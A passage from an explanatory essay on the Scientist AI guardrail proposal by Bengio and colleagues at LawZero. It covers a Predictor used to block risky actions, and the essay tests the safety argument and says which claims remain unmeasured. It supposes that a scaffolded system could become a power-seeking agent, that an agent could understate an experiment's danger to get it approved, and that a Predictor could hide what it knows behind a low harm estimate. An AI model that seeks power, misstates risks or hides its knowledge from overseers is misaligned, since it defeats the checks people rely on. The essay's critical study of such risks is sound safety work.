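| Double batch | 1% | 40% | 0.21 bits | 14% |
| Double batch with less cooling | 5% | 99% | 0.73 bits | 36% |

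Ranking experiments by information alone would select the most dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues would add a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much an action would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with doing nothing, and blocks the action if the increase reaches a limit. With a strict limit, the guardrail would allow only the heat test.

Someone brought goals back into the system by listing the experiments, choosing to rank them by information gain, naming overheating as the harm and setting the limit. If an engineer approves each experiment, these goals are hers. If a program repeatedly ranks the experiments and runs the best one by itself, the whole system is an information-seeking agent that uses the Predictor as its model of the world. Given an open-ended list of actions, it would have the same reason to seek power as the agents in the last section,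 and the guardrail would have to stop it. Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can turn the overall system into an agent, but their argument does not cover the safety of such systems.

Separating the parts is still useful because people can read the goals in the code, and the risk estimate comes from a component that training never rewarded for getting an experiment approved. An agent that wanted to run the experiment would have a reason to understate the experiment's danger.

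New results create another difficulty, because they would go into a larger dataset on which developers would train the next Predictor. The safety argument covers a single training run on a fixed dataset, not a series of runs in which each Predictor's advice helps determine the next one's training data. Bengio and colleagues point out that no run rewards the Predictor for manipulating later data. But even without manipulation, a mistake about which experiments are informative could keep the decisive evidence out of the dataset for many rounds.

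### Whether agents would do better research

One objection is that agents would outcompete the system because a competitive AI has to run experiments, ask questions and adapt. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do these things while the Predictor remains without goals. For example, the scaffold may search databases or run code and pass the results to the Predictor as information. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio calls the choice between agents and the benefits of AI a false one.

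The reply shows that such a system could do research, but not that it would do it as well as an agent. Developers currently improve agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the actions that lead to a solution. The 2026 paper warns that training the Predictor this way would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude. A laboratory using Scientist AI would therefore have to give up a method that has brought rapid gains in programming, or use it only on other components and accept the risks there.

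Bengio and colleagues also claim that the Predictor could in principle do everything a language model of the same size does, because their records keep all the information in the original text, but they have not tested whether training achieves this. To compare the two kinds of system fairly, researchers would give both the same open research questions and the same budget.

### Hidden beliefs

A more fundamental objection to any safety case that relies on an AI's honesty is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has computed internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A Predictor might represent in its network that an experiment is dangerous and still output a low probability of harm.

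Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into sentences, and the Predictor has to give those sentences consistent probabilities. A convincing explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would raise the training loss. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem, because some internal representations may have no equivalent in words.

They therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor at all. Group all possible Predictors by their loss, so that each group contains networks about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training could raise that share. Then at every stage of training,

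probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound follows directly from the definitions in a few lines of proof. It is useful only if C and R are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

The argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot and would have to miss a danger 100 times per user, or 10,000 times in all, for 100 users to be harmed. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise gradual manipulation, that one flaw could cause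 all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least 0.001.

Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Even a small R would not protect against someone using an honest Predictor to plan an attack.

### What LawZero has built, proved and measured

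LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the largest models. He wants that scale because he thinks a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors.

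The main published result, the 2026 paper, is theoretical and reports no experiments. It proves that the exact posterior has the symmetry described above and, under stated assumptions, the results about overconfidence and dangerous Predictors. It also specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is too strong, since a guardrail may withhold accurate answers and developers must give up some useful ways of training and selecting models.

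There is earlier evidence for one component. Researchers have trained networks to generate causal theories approximately in proportion to their posterior probabilities, but only for short theories in narrow fields. The 2025 paper acknowledges that nobody had shown how to scale these methods. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The announcement describes this work as planned and gives no measurements.

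Several central claims therefore remain untested at the scale the proposal needs: that a large Predictor would come close to the posterior, that it would distinguish what is true from what people write, that its training would rarely produce hidden goals, and that it could match agents in research. Bengio and colleagues suggest some practical tests, such as checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when someone paraphrases or translates a question. They leave the design of a version that acts on its own to later work, and LawZero says its current research is moving in that direction.
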